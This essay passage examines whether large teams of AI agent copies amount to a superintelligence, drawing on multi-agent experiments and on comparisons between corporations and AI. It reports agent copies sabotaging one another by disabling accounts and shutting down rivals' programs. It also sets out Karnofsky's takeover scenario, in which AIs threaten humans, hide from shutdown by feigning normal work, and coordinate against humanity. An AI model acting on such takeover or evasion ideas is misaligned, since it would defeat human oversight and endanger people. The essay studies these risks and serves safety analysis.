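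Another experiment tested whether agents share what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the decisive facts. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

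This result weakens the argument that copies would coordinate well because they can exchange so much data. The agents could have told each other everything in a few paragraphs. They failed because they didn't mention the important facts, or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. A faster connection would not fix that, although the Mythos 5 result suggests a better model might.

Copies of the same model can also end up with conflicting goals. Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began to sabotage each other's work by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. In 120 trials per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.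 The copies had the same training but were instructed to pursue different goals, so they lacked the shared purpose that Bostrom expected of identical programs. Anyone running a million copies would have to keep their instructions consistent.

The agents' similar habits also caused trouble. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another, agents competing for a computer's limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

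### The C compiler

Opus 4.6 coordinated badly in the game experiment, but an earlier project with the same model shows how much can depend on how people set up the work. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The finished compiler could build Linux, a full operating system.

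Carlini gave the team no central coordinator. Each agent claimed a task by adding a short file to a shared folder, and had to choose a different task if another agent had already claimed that one. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could work on a different failure.

Working in parallel stopped helping much when the agents tried to compile Linux with their own compiler, because Linux was a single large test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. Carlini got around this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. Different agents then met different bugs and could work in parallel again.

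The agents could do the work once a human had found a way to divide it. Ngo's argument assumes that AGIs will be able to divide the work themselves. The 1,000-agent Fermat team is more encouraging because an agent assigned the tasks, but people had already broken that problem into 60 statements.

### Judging what a team adds

A computer could automatically check the compiler and the mathematical proofs, which is not possible for most work. Such checks make a rare success easy to recognise and let each agent build on the others' results without having to trust them. The agents had no comparable way to check whether their fantasy game was fun. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that equally large teams would succeed in management or politics.

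A large team also uses a lot of computing power, and a single agent might have done just as well with the same amount. A fair test would give one agent as many tokens as the whole team, with both running the same model. If the single agent eventually reached the same result, the team would have added speed. If it never did, however long it worked, the team would have added ability, which sceptics doubt.

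Such a test is practical only for small teams, because one agent working at the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. Researchers can instead compare a team of communicating agents to the same number of agents working separately. Anthropic did something similar when it asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

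Within the core parts of each project, the team and the separate agents found roughly the same number of flaws per token. The team appears to have been about three times as efficient overall, but it could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to look in those core parts. Communication changed which flaws the agents found, with only 12 appearing on both lists. Members of the team also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

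Experts disagree about whether a fair test should favour a team of agents or a single agent. Brown thinks a team is less efficient because no member has all the relevant information. Cursor, which developed an AI coding tool, suspects that teams are effective because they divide the information. In its experiments, some agents only planned and others only carried out narrow tasks, so the planners did not fill their limited memory with details and the workers could concentrate on one piece. Both could be right, since a proof may depend on seeing how everything fits together while a large program may not.

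The answer may also change as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that a sufficiently capable model can gain less from working in a team. Yet in several of Anthropic's experiments, the newest models cooperated best, so better models may work better in teams even as they benefit less from them.

A team of agents could use 100 times as many tokens as a single agent and still be a superintelligence, because Genewein and colleagues' threshold concerns what a system achieves and how quickly. The waste would still matter to whoever paid for it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". That is a small price for such an important result but far too much for most office work.

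None of these teams consisted of human-level AGIs. Their members were far better than most people at mathematics and programming, but worse than many at judging whether a game was enjoyable or noticing that a colleague had missed something. Each agent's ability may therefore have contributed more to the Navier–Stokes proof than the team's size did. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a group of agents with ordinary human judgement might have avoided many of them.

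## Corporations as groups that already outperform individuals

Corporations are made up of people, while no AI team of 2026 had members that matched people in every way. People have also observed corporations for centuries. A large company can design an aircraft that none of its engineers could design alone. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are intelligent agents in their own right, and that people already share the planet with a second kind of intelligent being. If he is right, the history of corporations is useful evidence about what happens when groups become more capable than any individual.

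### Grace's argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used corporations to test the usual argument that superhuman AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. By "superhuman" she meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She set out the argument in three steps:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Systems that pursue goals are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goals may come to pursue them more consistently over time.
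2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Useful goals that avoid disaster seem hard to find, while goals that are useful for a time and then disastrous seem easy to find. Nobody knows how to give a system a specific goal in any case.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They might destroy humanity quickly, or they might gradually gain control because their greater intelligence helps them gather power and resources.

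She then replaced the AI systems with corporations. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A company that cares only about revenue could do well for years and then use its influence to harm everyone else, and nobody has a reliable way to give a company better goals. A large company can also draw on far more intelligence than any one person. A few details, such as the references to machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but Grace didn't think the argument needed them. The argument therefore implies that corporations will ruin humanity's future. Few people expect that, although corporations do cause serious problems, so the argument seems to prove too much.

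Grace named three ways the comparison might fail. People can restrain corporations to some extent because corporations consist of humans. Corporations may not be smart enough to be so dangerous, or coherent enough, meaning that their decisions may not consistently serve one goal. She accepted that any of these might be true. But anyone who relies on one of them has to add it to the argument about AI and explain why it protects us from corporations but not from AI.

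She was arguing against the inference from superhuman ability to catastrophe, not against Ngo's claim that many copies of an AGI could do much more than one, which other parts of her essay support. The Manhattan Project, she wrote, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not reduce it to an afternoon. She concluded that an AI would probably need to be the size of a society to achieve what societies achieve. A million copies of an AGI might be large enough.

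But she also noted that size doesn't help with every task. If the hardest mathematical problem anyone can solve is at level 9, humanity as a whole can't solve a problem at level 10. An AI that could solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would surpass all of humanity at that task.

In a separate objection, Grace pointed out that the standard argument omits how much total thinking the new AI systems would do. Systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Much of their work might go to tasks people had assigned, and only the work AIs devoted to gaining power would contribute to a takeover. She called the quantity of new cognitive labour an empirical question. It depends largely on the cost of running copies.

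### Whether corporations are superintelligent

The comparison with corporations creates a dilemma for anyone who calls a group of copies a superintelligence. If corporations are already superintelligent, the copies may be too, but that need not have drastic consequences. If corporations are not superintelligent, then being in a group isn't enough to make human-level minds superintelligent, and the copies would need some advantage that employees lack.

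Bostrom's definition rules out corporations by setting the threshold far above every existing system. He acknowledged that this ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and that humanity today might seem close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards. This makes "superintelligence" an awkward term for predictions, because the effects of an ability should depend on how great it is and who else has it, not on the year used to set the threshold.

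The definition shows how much the copies would have to achieve. Even if 1.2 million copies matched the labour of 5 million people, that would be less than two and a half times Walmart's workforce of about 2.1 million. If the copies worked no better than Walmart's staff, they would amount to another very large company.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses a much lower threshold. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligent because they all have abilities that people lack on their own. By this standard, even a small team of copies would qualify if it finished a job that one copy could not, so calling the team superintelligent would reveal very little about what else it could do.

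Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. One of his examples of a successful collective is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. It gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. A company made up only of copies would have no human workers to provide such feedback, so thousands of years of experience with human institutions offer limited reassurance that it would be safe.

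How far a corporation outperforms its members also depends on the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. In 2010, however, a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world Go champion, because the other employees could not have made the company's best player much better. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a large group of people who chose their moves together online.

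In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the video-maker Robert Miles uses a simple model to explain why groups struggle at such tasks. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a group always uses its members' best idea. The best of 100 independent ideas would average about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of 1.2 million about 198. (Miles quotes smaller gains, with about 135 for 1,000 people.) Increasing the group from 1,000 people to 1.2 million therefore adds only 33 points, and every idea the group has is still one that a single member could have had.

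Miles considers even this too optimistic, because people's ideas are often similar and a group may not recognise the best one. His example is a move that the AI program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought it was a mistake, but it largely decided the game. A company of human players would almost certainly have rejected the move if someone had suggested it.

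AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion. Corporations are superhuman at work that is easily divided among many people, such as designing every part of a smartphone, but at other work they are usually no better than their best members. Ten thousand average physicists, for example, would probably have failed to invent general relativity. The case for calling a group of copies superintelligent therefore depends on how copies differ from employees.

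### How copies differ from employees

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines a company where AGIs do every job, including management, though he is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right.

The first difference is that employees have their own interests, so they may hide mistakes or put their department ahead of the company. Patel expects copies to avoid this problem. He suggests that Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which would all follow the same plan. But the copies would also need consistent instructions, as Anthropic's experiment with three rival copies showed. Patel also expects a worse conflict between the AIs that run the company and its shareholders, who would understand very little of what the company was doing.

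Employees' separate interests also make companies safer. Arbital gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive killed. The company might benefit, but anyone who arranged the murder would take the legal risk and receive only some of the benefit, so an executive may refuse to do it. Copies that cared only about the company's success might cooperate better than employees, but the threat of personal punishment would not restrain them.

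A company also can't copy its best human workers. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI equivalents of Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers. Google could also copy a whole team of AIs that worked well together and give each copy a different project.

Miles's model suggests that copying a brilliant worker is a large advantage only if the copies don't all think alike. If one person's ideas average 140 instead of 100, with the same spread, the best of 1,000 independent ideas from copies of that person would average about 205. That is better than the 198 expected from 1.2 million ordinary people. But if every copy had the same idea, the average would be only 140, which is worse than the 165 expected from 1,000 ordinary people who think independently.

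Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why an exceptional corporation doesn't clone itself and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who are not easy to copy. A firm made of AIs could copy its staff, knowledge and culture together, so successful firms could spread much faster. Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, because a very large firm can lose touch with what customers want unless profits and losses correct its plans.

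Copies could also think faster, whereas joining a company doesn't speed up anyone's thoughts. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace imagines someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company's greater intelligence helps only through procedures it developed months or years earlier. Miles adds that corporations are controllable partly because they react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up.

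Patel imagines an AI chief executive that spends millions of hours thinking about strategy. A company could fit a million hours of thought into a year by running 114 copies continuously at human speed or one copy at 114 times human speed. Only the single fast copy would be better than a corporation at reasoning that must be done in sequence.

Perhaps the most important difference for human safety is that corporations depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers and taxpayers. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AIs did most of the work, companies would need people less, and a state that taxed AI profits would have less reason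 to represent its citizens.

This is the kind of explanation Grace asked for, because it helps explain why corporations have not destroyed humanity but would not apply to copies that had replaced human workers. It also suggests a different danger from the one in the standard argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence without any AI trying to seize power.

Corporations have a legal advantage over AI systems, however, because they can own property, sign contracts and sue, while AI systems generally cannot. Grace notes that if the income from AI work goes to the systems' owners, it will be harder for the systems to accumulate power. A million capable copies with no money or legal standing might have less influence than an ordinary company, unless people put them in charge of one.

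### Replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs only a small share of the world's people, and its employees don't all want the same things and are hard to coordinate. They argue that AI developers, by contrast, will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower everyone. That is a good reason to worry about future AI, but it doesn't show that copies of a human-level system would be dangerous before further improvements. Jenner and Treutlein also think that competition between companies might eventually have very bad results, though much more slowly than AI would.

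The research group AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, repeated her comparison in 2024 in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It also suggested that people might control AI systems much as they control companies, by keeping track of which ones they can trust and making them compete for customers. A reader replied in the LessWrong comments that some corporations could threaten humanity's existence if nobody restrained them, and doubted that the same restraints would work as well on AI. Multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to reduce their taxes, and a company with a vast supply of AI labour could search for loopholes in every law.

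Another reply is that Grace should have considered governments. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the most capable human organisations are the natural comparison for the most capable AI systems. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Some have also seized great power and brought disaster to millions of people.

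This history makes the record of corporations much less reassuring, since corporations may behave better partly because governments don't let them keep nuclear weapons. It also weakens one of Grace's possible explanations for why corporations have been relatively safe, which is that they consist of humans. Governments do too, and that did not prevent the disasters. The history doesn't prove that powerful groups destroy humanity, however, because no government has ever ruled the whole world.

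### Power without greater intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a group of AIs might not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He supposes that AIs have roughly human abilities and cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they might want to do this and asks whether they would succeed.

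Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations, a thousand times as many as in the calculation that gave 1.2 million copies. He also assumes that each copy needs the same computing power as in that calculation. The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, or roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The smaller training run would give about 300,000 copies.

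The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, and Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions. He says the AIs could guard against people turning off the servers by persuading or threatening humans into renting property for them, or by making it look as if they were still doing their normal work. He doesn't think spreading AI across many companies and governments would help if all the AIs were willing to cooperate against humans.

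That condition is hard to meet. Many military coups fail because the plotters can't rely on one another, and the AIs would have to organise theirs in secret. Copies of the same model might coordinate more easily than soldiers do, but in experiments they have often done so badly.

Not every copy would need to take part. If 1% of the work of 300 million copies went towards gaining power, that would equal the work of 3 million people, more than the active and reserve membership of the US armed forces. With 300,000 copies, it would equal the work of only 3,000 people, and humanity would have a much better chance of noticing and stopping them.

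One group can conquer another without being more intelligent. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, who had better weapons and found local allies but were no cleverer than the people they defeated. A huge population of human-level copies might similarly overpower a divided humanity without meeting Ngo's standard for superintelligence, which assumes that humanity is coordinated. A group that met that standard might still have little power if people chose its tasks, controlled its computers and owned everything it produced.
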